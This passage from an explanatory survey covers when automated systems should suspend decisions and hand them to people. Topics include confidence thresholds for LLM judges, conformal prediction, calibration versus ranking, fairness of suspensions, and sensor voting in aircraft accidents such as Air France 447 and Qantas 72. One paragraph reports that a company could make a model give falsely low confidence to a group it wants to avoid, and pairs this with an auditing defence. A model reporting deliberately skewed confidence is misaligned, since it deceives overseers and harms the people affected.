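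The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold that meets this condition on the labelled sample. In 2,000 simulated repetitions, it chose a threshold that broke the two-point limit on the remaining cases 40% to 50% of the time, however large the sample. By going as low as the sample permitted, it used up the whole allowance and left no margin for chance. Li and colleagues' alternative requires a pessimistic estimate to meet the limit:

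d̄ − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02,

where d̄ is the average difference in accuracy on n labelled cases and s is its standard deviation. With about 100 labels, this reduced the failures to about 5%. In one sample of 100, a threshold of 0.90 lost exactly two points, which satisfied the obvious method. The pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3 points, so the researchers moved to 0.95, which lost none.

They also found that a threshold for one kind of work may be useless for another. They could stay within half a point of GPT-6 without sending it any cases from a set of everyday comparisons, but they had to send it 90% of difficult problems in reasoning, mathematics and coding. They chose thresholds using 100 labels for each of two workloads, then ran a live test on 570 new pairs of answers. JEV and GPT-6 together matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 76.1% for JEV alone, but 74% of the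 pairs had to go to GPT-6.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a formal guarantee without assuming that the model's probabilities are right. The system lists the plausible answers and decides only if there is exactly one. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues used this method to tell ambiguous cases from novel ones.

Suppose a lender calculates a strangeness score for each of 99 past cases that have known outcomes and were not used to train the model. For a new applicant, it lists every possible answer whose score is no higher than the 95th smallest of the 99. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the true answer has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95 and therefore on the list. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a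 poor model leaves more answers on the lists and so causes more suspensions.

The argument holds only if the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. A recession that changes who repays would break this assumption. Variants exist for other situations, including inputs with missing values. The standard 95% guarantee is an average over all cases, so the rate for a particular kind of applicant may be lower.

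Nor does it promise that 95% of the automated decisions will be right. For yes-or-no decisions, a list with both answers on it can't be wrong, and an empty list always is. If ε is the overall error rate of the lists, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that the error rate among the decided cases is

(ε − share of empty lists) / (share of lists with one answer).

With ε = 0.05, no empty lists and one answer left in 40% of cases, the system is wrong in 0.05/0.40 = 12.5% of its decisions. Several earlier papers had used incorrect versions of this formula. A lender can estimate the error rate for a large batch before it knows who has repaid, by counting the empty lists and the lists with a single answer. A batch of 1,000 with 10 empty lists and 400 single answers has an estimated error rate of (50 − 10)/400 = 10%.

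The user can't always get the coverage they want either. On a dataset about whether chemicals biodegrade, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues' simplest method gave a single answer for at most about 40% of cases, whatever the value of ε, so at least about 60% were suspended.

*Risk control* directly limits the error rate among the decided cases by setting the threshold. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, describe two families of methods. One extends conformal prediction to other measures of error, and the other treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. For example, a lender might want 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its automated decisions are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of no errors in 59 decisions would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A threshold fixed in advance therefore passes if the system gets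 all 59 labelled cases right. If the lender tries many thresholds, one may pass by chance, so the test must be stricter.

Some users of conformal prediction do not rely on its guarantee. *Conformalized prescriptive machine learning for uncertainty-aware automated decision making* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2024) applies the method at BMW, where customers can ask the company to help pay for a repair after the warranty has ended. The system first predicts whether BMW will pay nothing, part or all of the cost, and then predicts the size of any partial payment. It sends a request to staff if the list of plausible answers is empty or too long. Haas and Hüllermeier varied ε to change how many requests were automated, and let managers choose from the resulting trade-offs. Automating about 70% of requests instead of all of them raised accuracy on the automated ones, measured as agreement with past staff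 decisions, from 92% to 98% for labour costs and from 90% to 98% for parts. Haas and Hüllermeier note that staff chose to pay 50% suspiciously often, perhaps as a default, so a confident prediction may only reproduce a habit.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches observed accuracy, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. It *ranks* well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other. If a model is right on 90% of cases and gives every case a score of 0.90, its calibration is perfect, but the score doesn't help find the errors. If it instead gives 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one, its calibration is poor, but a threshold between the two values catches every error.

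The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Ranking determines the shape of the risk-coverage curve, but the scores must also be calibrated for a threshold of 0.95 to fall at the point on the curve that Chow's rule specifies.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared real systems with a perfect ranking, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. If a model is right on a share a of all cases, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy at any coverage up to a. Beyond that point the system has to start accepting errors, and its accuracy at coverage c is a/c. The invented loan model is right on 90% of cases, so with a perfect ranking it could decide 900 of the 1,000 without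 a mistake. At 80% coverage it is only 95% accurate, which leaves a gap of five percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

- *Irreducible noise.* Two applicants with identical files may have different outcomes, and no model can tell them apart.
- *Approximation error.* The model may be too simple to capture the real pattern, for example if repayment depends on a combination of income and debt but the model considers each separately.
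- *Ranking error.* The score may put some cases that the model is likely to get wrong above others that it is likely to get right.
- *Statistical noise.* A finite set of labelled cases gives an imprecise curve. This term halves when the number of cases quadruples.
- *Practical slack.* Training may stop short of the best available model, or the cases in use may differ from those in training.

Part of the gap can't be closed, because the perfect ranking doesn't account for irreducible noise. A larger model usually reduces both approximation error and ranking error, so engineers can't always tell how much of the gap comes from each.

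Engineers often respond to a disappointing curve by recalibrating the scores, but most recalibration methods keep the scores in the same order. If 0.7 becomes 0.8 and 0.9 becomes 0.95, the same cases still rank highest. A system that accepts the top 80% therefore accepts the same cases as before, and the gap at that coverage does not change.

The most widely used method, *temperature scaling*, is a partial exception. It divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and with three or more possible answers this can change how cases rank by confidence. For example, one case might have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. Dividing the raw outputs by 0.5 changes the top probabilities to 0.51 and 0.63, so the second case then ranks higher. These changes in ranking explain why some studies have found small benefits from temperature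 scaling. Another method, histogram binning, can make the ranking worse, because it gives many cases the same score and leaves the choice among them to chance.

Rabanser and Papernot tested these points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, using three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because cases on which the networks disagreed moved down the ranking. In other experiments, the gap grew when people disagreed about the right label, when the model was too simple, and when test images came from a different source, such as tissue slides from another hospital. Their main tests used synthetic data and images, and they treated all errors as equally serious.

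To find out whether the ranking could be better, they also suggest training a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. If it predicts those errors better than the first model's own confidence score does, the score is missing useful information.

### Gating a language model's answers

Alves and Vermeersch trained a second model of this kind for gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google language model with about two billion parameters, which they kept unchanged. The language model answered 88,086 training questions and 10,705 test questions. Over 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, in which the answer appears in a passage supplied with the question. The rest came from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. A program graded the answers against reference answers and marked 81% of the test answers correct.

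After the model finishes an answer, its last layer holds 2,304 numbers that depend on the whole question and answer. Alves and Vermeersch fitted a simple formula, which they call the confidence score head, to estimate from these numbers whether the answer is right. The formula passes a weighted sum of the numbers through an S-shaped curve, and fitting it took less than two minutes. For commercial models whose internal numbers are hidden, they trained alternatives that use only the text of the question and answer.

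They compared these with scores that need no training. One was the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, and another came from Laya, an open model that outputs probabilities instead of text. They also prompted gemma to state its confidence along with its answer, and to grade the answer in a separate call. The table gives the calibration error (the average difference between score and accuracy, before any rescaling), the AUROC, and the share of answers the system could automate at 95% accuracy.

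| Source of the score | Calibration error | AUROC | Automated at 95% accuracy | Same, on six new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score head | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Best text-only model (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Average word probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Grading in a separate call | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
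| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The stated confidence is among the best calibrated scores but is useless for gating. It took only eight values across the 10,705 answers, most of them close to the model's average accuracy. The head has one of the worst calibration errors because its scores are too low, and the threshold that gave 95% accuracy was only 0.53. Rescaling cut the head's calibration error to 0.006 and left its AUROC at 0.88. Rescaling can't make the stated confidence useful for gating, because that would require changing the order of the answers.

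At the 95% target, 43% of the answers left for review were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers would spend more of their time on wrong answers. To check whether the thresholds had met their targets by luck, Alves and Vermeersch chose each one using nine-tenths of the test answers and applied it to the remaining tenth. The head still met its targets, but one of the text-only models, set for 97% accuracy, achieved only 94.2%.

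The results were much weaker on six other question-answering datasets, which included biomedical questions and school examinations. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the accuracy of the answers the head accepted fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a new threshold chosen on the new answers, the system could automate only 20.7% of them at 95% accuracy. This is partly because gemma got only 65% of these questions right, which left more errors to screen out. The head also ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.83, and the study can't show how much each effect contributed.

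Gemma is a small model, so the failure of its stated confidence may not apply to larger ones. Li and colleagues prompted GPT-6 to state probabilities for its verdicts, and these had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91 on three benchmarks. Choosing between given verdicts is a different task from answering questions, but the result shows that stated confidence can rank verdicts well. It can also fail in strong models. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge general prose with no reference text to check against, it was right only 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96.

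### Two errors and 237 reviews

A badly placed threshold can send too many cases for review even when the confidence scores rank them well. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained a network to sort photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect. It was right on 268 of 270 test images. Their system sent an image to a person if the network's confidence was below 0.90, or if its top two answers were less than 0.10 apart. The second condition made no difference to the result. The system sent 237 images (88%) for review, including both errors.

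| Confidence | Images | Errors | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 2 | Review |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0 | Review |
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 0 | Automatic decision |

A threshold of 0.60 would have caught both errors with 14 reviews. At $10 a review and $200 an error, the study's threshold costs $2,370 in reviews and prevents $400 of errors. It would be cheaper than letting the network decide everything only if an error cost more than $1,185.

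The images in the middle band had an average confidence of 80%, but the network was right on all of them. Rescaling could help a great deal with this calibration problem, since both errors are already among the 14 lowest-scoring images. If the scores matched the network's accuracy, a threshold of 0.90 would send far fewer images for review.

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya fixed their thresholds before the test without trying to optimise them, and they recommend recalibration before any use in a factory. The threshold of 0.60 looked better only after the test, and its advantage depends on two errors. All 33 automatic decisions were correct, but this isn't strong evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 89.4% to 100%. When the researchers added mild blur, noise and changes in brightness, the network's accuracy fell from 99% to 88%, and with stronger distortion it fell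 below 40%. A threshold chosen on clean photographs might let many of those errors through.

### When suspensions fall unevenly on different groups

A confidence threshold that reduces errors overall can increase the error rate for some groups. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Jones and colleagues which found that abstention harmed some demographic groups even where it improved overall accuracy. This can happen if a model assigns unusually high confidence to its errors about one group. In the following invented example, a lender has 900 applicants from a majority group and 100 from a minority with foreign credit histories, which the model misreads.

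| | Error rate if the model decides all cases | Cases decided with a threshold | Errors among those | Error rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (900) | 10% | 760 | 28 | 3.7% |
| Minority (100) | 20% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Everyone (1,000) | 11% | 800 | 40 | 5% |

The lender's error rate falls from 11% to 5%. However, 60% of minority applicants' cases are suspended, compared with 16% for majority applicants, and the minority applicants who still get an automated decision face a higher error rate than before.

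A separate threshold for each group may not solve this. If the model's wrong answers about the minority get higher confidence scores than its right ones, raising the minority's threshold increases the share of errors among the decided cases. The model needs better data about foreign credit histories, or a score that ranks those applicants properly. For this reason, some researchers change how the model is trained. Lenders and colleagues describe a method by Lee and colleagues that adds a penalty based on performance in each group, and a similar one by Shah and colleagues for predicting quantities. Schreuder and Chzhen studied in theory how to minimise errors while deciding a fixed share of cases and meeting a fairness condition.

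Conformal prediction can give each group its own guarantee. In the version that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call Mondrian, the system compares a new case only with past cases in the same category, so the 5% error rate applies within each category. Small groups have more decisions suspended as a result. If a category has fewer than 19 past cases, the method can't rule out any answer at the 5% level, so every applicant in it goes to review. A group whose outcomes are harder to predict will also get more two-answer lists. Waiting times may therefore remain unequal even though the guarantee equalises the error rate of the lists.

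Lenders and colleagues propose a system that suspends decisions for apparent unfairness as well as for low confidence. It works in four steps:

1. Search the model's past predictions for rules that point to discrimination. In their example, the model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree, but for only 40% of others with the same degree.
2. If a new case fits such a rule, find the most similar people in a favoured reference group, such as white men, and the most similar people outside it. Flag the prediction as unfair if favourable outcomes are much more common in the reference group.
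3. Suspend unflagged predictions when their confidence is below a threshold, as usual.
4. Suspend flagged predictions when their confidence is *high*. If a prediction is both flagged and uncertain, reverse it automatically.

The reviewer can see which rule and which comparison led to the flag, and so judge whether the difference in treatment is justified. Lenders and colleagues report smaller differences between groups in error rates and in favourable decisions among the cases that the system did not suspend. Whether the whole process becomes fairer depends on how reviewers decide the suspended cases.

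The automatic reversal is harder to defend. Lenders and colleagues argue that an unfair and uncertain prediction is probably wrong, and reversing a nearly 50-50 prediction reduces accuracy only slightly on average. But Chow's rule would send these cases to a person first, and here nobody reviews them. The system also needs each applicant's sex and race when it decides, which US law generally forbids creditors to consider.

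A company could also suspend decisions unevenly on purpose, by making its model report low confidence for people the company would rather not serve. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) showed that a company could do this while keeping the model's accuracy high. The proposed defence combines a calibration audit with technical proof of how the model produced its outputs. If a model gives a group confidence scores around 0.60 but is right about its members 95% of the time, the auditor has reason to investigate.

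## Suspending when sensors disagree (from the 1960s)

A second measurement of the same quantity often catches a false reading that a confidence threshold misses because it falls in the normal range. In the 1960s, designers of spacecraft computers, which nobody could repair in flight, installed two or three of each critical part and compared their outputs. Aircraft designers do the same with sensors. Comparison detects faults well, but it is harder to identify the faulty source or to hand the problem to a person at short notice.

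### Testing the difference between two sensors

Suppose an aircraft has two airspeed probes. If the true speed is v, their readings are

x₁ = v + e₁  and  x₂ = v + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are errors that average zero. The difference between the readings is d = e₁ − e₂. The true speed has dropped out, so d stays near zero when the pilot accelerates, while a control chart of either probe alone would signal. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

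σ_d² = σ₁² + σ₂².

If each probe has a standard deviation of 2 knots, the difference between two probes has a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8 knots, so the three-sigma limits are ±8.5 knots. Readings of 271 and 275 knots differ by 4 knots, so they agree. A blocked probe is easy to detect. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of the loss of Air France flight 447, gives an example in which ice lowers the indicated speed from 272 knots to 97.

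Smaller faults take longer to find. If one probe starts to read 2.8 knots low, the difference between the probes shifts by one standard deviation. A three-sigma chart takes 44 readings on average to detect that shift, and a CUSUM takes about ten. A noisy second probe weakens the test. If its standard deviation is 5 knots instead of 2, the limits widen to ±16 knots.

Engineers often add a time condition so that a momentary glitch does not disable a good sensor. ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), an Australian accident report, describes how the Airbus A330's flight-control computers checked the wing's angle to the oncoming air, called the *angle of attack*. They compared three readings 25 times a second. If one differed from the middle reading by more than a set amount for over a second, the computers ignored its source for the rest of the flight.

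Any error that both probes share cancels out along with the true speed, so two probes that both read 40 knots low pass the test.

### How many sources it takes

When two probes read 272 and 97 knots, at least one is wrong, but there is no way to tell which from the difference alone. Florida State University's lecture notes on redundant hardware make the same point about two computer modules with different outputs.

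Outside knowledge can sometimes show which sensor is wrong. An airliner in cruise cannot lose 175 knots in a second, so a probe that shows such a drop is probably faulty. Two copies are also enough if each has its own error check. NASA describes an early space computer with duplicate memories that switched to the other copy when one produced an error. It could keep working unless both failed at the same storage location.

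With three sources, the system can take a majority vote or use the median. If the probes read 272, 270 and 97 knots, the median is 270, while the average is a useless 213. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) analysed two-out-of-three voting inside a computer's circuits and checked the calculations by simulating component failures on an IBM 704.

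If each source is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of three are wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For p = 1%, this is 0.0297% + 0.0001%, or about 0.03%. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Acts on a wrong value | Suspends |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | never |
| Two sensors, which must agree | at most 0.01% | about 2% |
| Three sensors, majority vote | at most 0.03% | at most 0.03% |

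With the third sensor, the system hardly ever has to stop, but it is no less likely to act on a wrong value than it would be with two. Two sensors are therefore a good choice if stopping is safe and causes little disruption. Otherwise, three are a good choice.

The calculation also assumes that the voting circuit never fails. If it fails 0.1% of the time, the total failure rate rises to about 0.13%, mostly because of the voting circuit. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore included imperfect voting circuits in their analysis.

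Three sources may not be enough if a faulty one can send different values to different receivers. Suppose computers A, B and C exchange readings so that all three can use the same value, but C sends 200 to A and 300 to B. When B tells A that it received 300, A cannot tell whether C sent two different values or B passed on the wrong one. Adding a fourth computer, D, solves this. A, B and D each receive C's reading once directly and twice through the others, and take the median of the three values. If only one of the four computers is faulty, the working ones end up with the same value. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that tolerating m such faults requires at least 3m + 1 computers, unless the messages carry signatures that a faulty computer cannot forge.

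### When sources fail together

The 0.03% figure holds only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose each sensor is still wrong 1% of the time, but a tenth of those errors come from a cause that affects every sensor at once, such as ice. That shared cause alone makes the vote fail 0.1% of the time, more than three times the total failure rate for independent sensors.

| Share of each sensor's errors with a common cause | Two of three wrong | Three of five wrong |
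|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.124% | 0.101% |
| 50% | 0.507% | 0.500% |

Adding two more sensors reduces the failure rate by a factor of 30 when errors are independent, but makes almost no difference when half of the errors have a common cause.

Designers therefore try to make the copies different. The ATSB reports that the A330's primary and secondary flight control computers had different hardware and software and were in separate parts of the aircraft. Each primary computer had two channels that checked each other, and separate teams wrote the software for each channel. Both teams worked from the same specification, however, so an error in it would appear in both channels.

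### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's two doctors

Two diagnoses can't be subtracted from each other the way two airspeeds can. The American statistician Arthur Dempster published a rule for combining evidence of this kind in 1967, and Glenn Shafer built a theory around it in 1976. Each source has a total *mass* of 1, which is divided among sets of possible answers. A set can contain several answers, so the evidence can be vague. *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* gives the example of a patient whose jaundice may be caused by hepatitis, cirrhosis, a gallstone or pancreatic cancer. If a test points to liver disease in general, its mass goes to the pair "hepatitis or cirrhosis" without being divided between them. The theory assumes that exactly one answer on the list is true.

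To combine two sources, multiply each mass from one by each mass from the other and give the product to the answers that the two sets have in common. Some pairs of sets have nothing in common. The total of their products is the *conflict mass*, K. Dempster's rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − K so that the masses again add up to 1:

m(X) = [ sum of m₁(Y) × m₂(Z) over all pairs whose overlap is X ] / (1 − K).

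Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who invented fuzzy logic, found a case in which this gives a surprising answer. In *Zadeh Example*, doctor A gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and a 0.01 probability of a brain tumour. Doctor B gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The products are as follows.

| | B: concussion (0.99) | B: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| A: meningitis (0.99) | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
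| A: tumour (0.01) | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, tumour |

K is 0.9999. The only product left is the 0.0001 for a tumour, and dividing it by 1 − K gives 1. Under the rule, the patient is certain to have a disease that both doctors thought very unlikely.

If a system reports only the final masses, this case would pass any confidence threshold. The system should check K before dividing and suspend the decision if K is too high. However, K also rises when sources are merely unsure. If both doctors give 0.5 to meningitis and 0.5 to a tumour, K is 0.5 even though their opinions are identical. If both divided their belief equally among ten diseases, K would be 0.9. A high K is therefore good evidence of contradiction only if each source was fairly sure of its answer.

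Other rules differ mainly in what they do with the conflict. These are their results for the two doctors.

| Rule | Treatment of conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discard it and rescale | Tumour 100% |
| Yager | Count it as ignorance | Tumour 0.01%, undecided 99.99% |
| Smets | Keep it as a separate total | Tumour 0.01%, conflict 99.99% |
| Disjunctive | Assume only that at least one doctor is right | Meningitis or concussion 98.01%, other combinations 1.99% |
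| Averaging | Take the mean of the two opinions | Meningitis 49.5%, concussion 49.5%, tumour 1% |

Yager's rule, Smets's rule and the disjunctive rule all show that the case is unresolved, which suits a system that can suspend its decision. Averaging also shows a near tie here, but in general it can give the same result for two confident doctors who contradict each other as for two who are both undecided.

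Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that its answer follows from the inputs. Doctor A gave concussion no mass, and doctor B gave none to meningitis. If both doctors are fully reliable and the list of diseases is complete, a tumour is the only possibility left. Bayes' theorem would give the same answer from the same zeros. On this view, the mistake is treating the doctors as infallible.

A little doubt changes the result a great deal. Suppose each doctor's masses shrink by 1%, and the spare 0.01 goes to "any of the three". The combined mass for a tumour then falls from 100% to 1.5%, with 49% each for meningitis and concussion. This is a good defence of the rule as mathematics, but an answer that changes this much when assumed reliability changes by 1% is a poor basis for automatic action. Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, recast the theory as a form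 of database retrieval to clear up some of the controversy.

Whoever takes over the case needs the doctors' reasons more than a combined number. Saffiotti's *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty* reviews a suitable alternative, Cohen's model of endorsements, which records the reasons for and against each conclusion.

### Air France 447: a justified stop and a failed handover

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It had three independent systems for measuring airspeed. The flight-control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the others, the computers dropped it and averaged the remaining two. If those two also disagreed, the computers rejected both. The autopilot needed at least two valid sources.

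At 2:10:05, the airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because their angle of attack is too high. This suspension was justified because the computers had no reliable airspeed, and the crew's procedure for unreliable airspeed also called for disconnecting the autopilot.

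Blockages of this kind usually clear within a minute or two, but after the handover the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night and in turbulence, while working out what had failed. According to BEA, they received no message that the speeds were unreliable. The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply and kept it too high. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled within a minute, and it hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

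The stall warning had its own suspension rule. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning to prevent false alarms on the ground or in very slow airflow. During the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then pulled back and the warning stopped. Silence could mean either that the aircraft was safe or that the alarm had no usable data, and the pilots could not easily tell which.

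### XL Airways Germany 888T: the correct sensor loses the vote

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast near Perpignan during a flight to check its systems before its return to Air New Zealand. All seven people on board died. David and Sartorius, who worked on BEA's investigation, describe it in *Hands across the sea* (2011).

Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze at altitude. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* places the failure in level flight at about 32,000 feet, after which both sensors stayed stuck at the same value. As the aircraft slowed down later, the third sensor's reading rose correctly, but it now disagreed with the other two.

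The automated decision was not suspended when it needed to be. At about 4,000 feet, the crew reduced speed to check that the computers would prevent a stall. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official report, the frozen readings had disabled that protection without the crew knowing. The crew waited for the computers to step in but got a stall warning instead, which David and Sartorius take as evidence that the third sensor was still working.

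The warning could sound because a single sensor was enough to set it off. According to BEA's report on flight 447, the A330's warning uses the highest valid reading of the three sensors instead of a vote. If each sensor has an independent 1% chance of error, such an alarm has up to a 3% chance of sounding falsely, but it misses a real danger only if all three sensors fail. Using the highest reading suits a function that only warns, but voting is better for one that moves the controls.

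The automatic system did hand over some control, but at a bad moment. The captain responded to the warning by adding thrust and lowering the nose. Soon afterwards the flight controls switched to their most basic mode, which has no automatic trim. The trim system had already moved the horizontal tail to its full nose-up position as the aircraft slowed. To recover, the captain needed to turn the trim wheel by hand or reduce thrust for long enough, and he did neither. The nose rose above 50 degrees and he lost control.

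### Qantas 72: a suspension that ended too soon

Seven weeks before the Perpignan crash, a Qantas A330 with 315 people on board was cruising towards Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief, false readings. The autopilot disconnected and the captain flew by hand. Two minutes later the flight-control computers pushed the nose down so abruptly that people not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

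The computers used the median for most measurements but not for the angle of attack. Sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage, and when the aircraft slipped sideways through the air both could be wrong in the same way, outvoting sensor 1 on the left. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with the third as a check. ATSB reconstructs the procedure as follows:

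1. If sensor 1 or 2 strays too far from the median of all three, stop using current readings and hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the stray reading lasts longer than a second, ignore its source for the rest of the flight.
3. Otherwise, after 1.2 seconds, accept the next readings from sensors 1 and 2 without comparing them with the third.

The flaw was in step 3. A spike in sensor 1 started the hold but ended too soon for step 2 to apply. When the hold expired, 1.2 seconds after that spike began, sensor 1 was spiking again. The computers averaged its false reading of 50.6 degrees with the correct 2.3 degrees from sensor 2 and got about 26 degrees, which would mean a severe stall. They moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, to push the nose down. For about two seconds the captain's stick had no effect.

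The system was therefore right to suspend the bad reading, but it ended the suspension wrongly. Airbus's engineers had not foreseen this pattern, which occurred once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. They later redesigned the procedure.

The two channels of each computer read the sensors at slightly different times, so during a spike they received different values from the same source. The resulting disagreement between the channels removed the first computer from control of the elevators. The computers that took over had the same flaw, and a second, milder dive came 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first.

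The same engineers had considered whether two angle-of-attack sensors could fail alike and outvote the correct one. They judged this "extremely improbable", a certification term for less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours. If each sensor failed independently once in 100,000 flight hours, the chance of two failing in the same hour would be about three in ten billion. But the failures on the A320 at Perpignan were not independent, because a single rinse disabled two sensors.

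### The Boeing 737 MAX: no comparison at all

The two 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in 2019, killed 346 people, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's report on the aircraft's return to service after a 20-month review. Both involved a control function called MCAS. According to FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report to the US aviation regulator, MCAS adjusts the tail to push the nose down, which improves the aircraft's handling at certain speeds and angles of attack.

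The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. FAA (2020) lists this as the first safety issue. Without comparing the two sensors' readings, MCAS could not distinguish a false high reading from a real one, so it had no basis for suspending itself.

There was also no handover, because MCAS operates only while a pilot is flying by hand. The crews had to recognise that an automatic function was working against them and counteract it. They had to do this more than once because MCAS could reset and issue its command again, which is the second issue on the FAA's list.

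According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, the redesigned MCAS compares both sensors before it activates, acts only once, and cannot move the nose further than a pilot can correct with the control column. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* adds that the aircraft must alert the crew when the sensors disagree.

Two sensors are a reasonable choice here because MCAS can stay off whenever they disagree, so it doesn't need to identify the faulty one. The aircraft then loses some help with handling, which is a much smaller loss than losing the autopilot in cruise. Comparing the sensors would still miss a fault that froze both at the same value, but the limits on how often and how strongly MCAS acts would reduce the harm.

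### What a sudden handover asks of a person

A loan officer can leave a suspended file until the afternoon, but the pilots of Air France 447 had only 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the start of the sustained stall warning. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of those seconds, while the list of failure messages on the screen kept changing. BEA concluded that any crew would naturally be surprised in the first few seconds. The designers had counted on crews to respond correctly, but when BEA studied earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise, it found that crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed and that most who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant.

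In the version of Chow's rule that allows for reviewers' mistakes, a higher error rate after the handover makes suspension less worthwhile. That rate depends on conditions as well as skill. The Qantas crew also lost their autopilot in cruise and had alarms they couldn't silence, but they had daylight and clear weather, and only one of their three air data sources was faulty. The captain saw that his own speed and altitude readings were fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady. He in effect took a two-out-of-three vote, flew by the steady instruments and landed safely.

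The Air France pilots may not have been able to do the same, because ice had affected more than one probe. One pilot switched his colleague's display to another source just as the original source was about to recover, which prolonged the false reading.

Briefly holding the last good value can give people time to respond. It is often safer than an abrupt release, provided the system checks new readings before using them, which the Qantas computers did not do. When the Air France autopilot disconnected, the engines held their last thrust setting until a pilot changed it, but nothing kept the wings level, and the aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees in two seconds before anyone touched the controls.

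Automation that resumes after a suspension can also mislead the people in charge. After the Air France autopilot disconnected, a pilot had to press a button to re-engage it. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the pilots' displays, came back by itself about a second after two speed sources agreed again, and it disappeared and returned several times. Just before the lasting stall warning, it reappeared in a different mode, and the bars indicated a climb at 1,400 feet per minute when the aircraft needed to descend. BEA suggests that the bars' return made them look trustworthy and the stall warning look false, and it questions whether they should come back without action from the crew.

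## Suspending when data are missing (from 1976)

A computer can compare two conflicting airspeeds, but it has nothing to compare when a field is blank. Detecting the gap is easy, but it is harder to find out why the value is missing and whether knowing it would change the decision. In 1976 the American statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three kinds, based on what affects the chance that a value is missing.

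### Three reasons for a blank income field

In *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) state Rubin's definitions using a *mask*, M, a list with a 1 for each missing field and a 0 for each field present. X stands for the true values of all fields, including the missing ones.

- *Missing completely at random:* P(M = m | X) = P(M = m). The gap has nothing to do with the data. For example, a faulty web form loses one income in fifty, whoever the applicant is.
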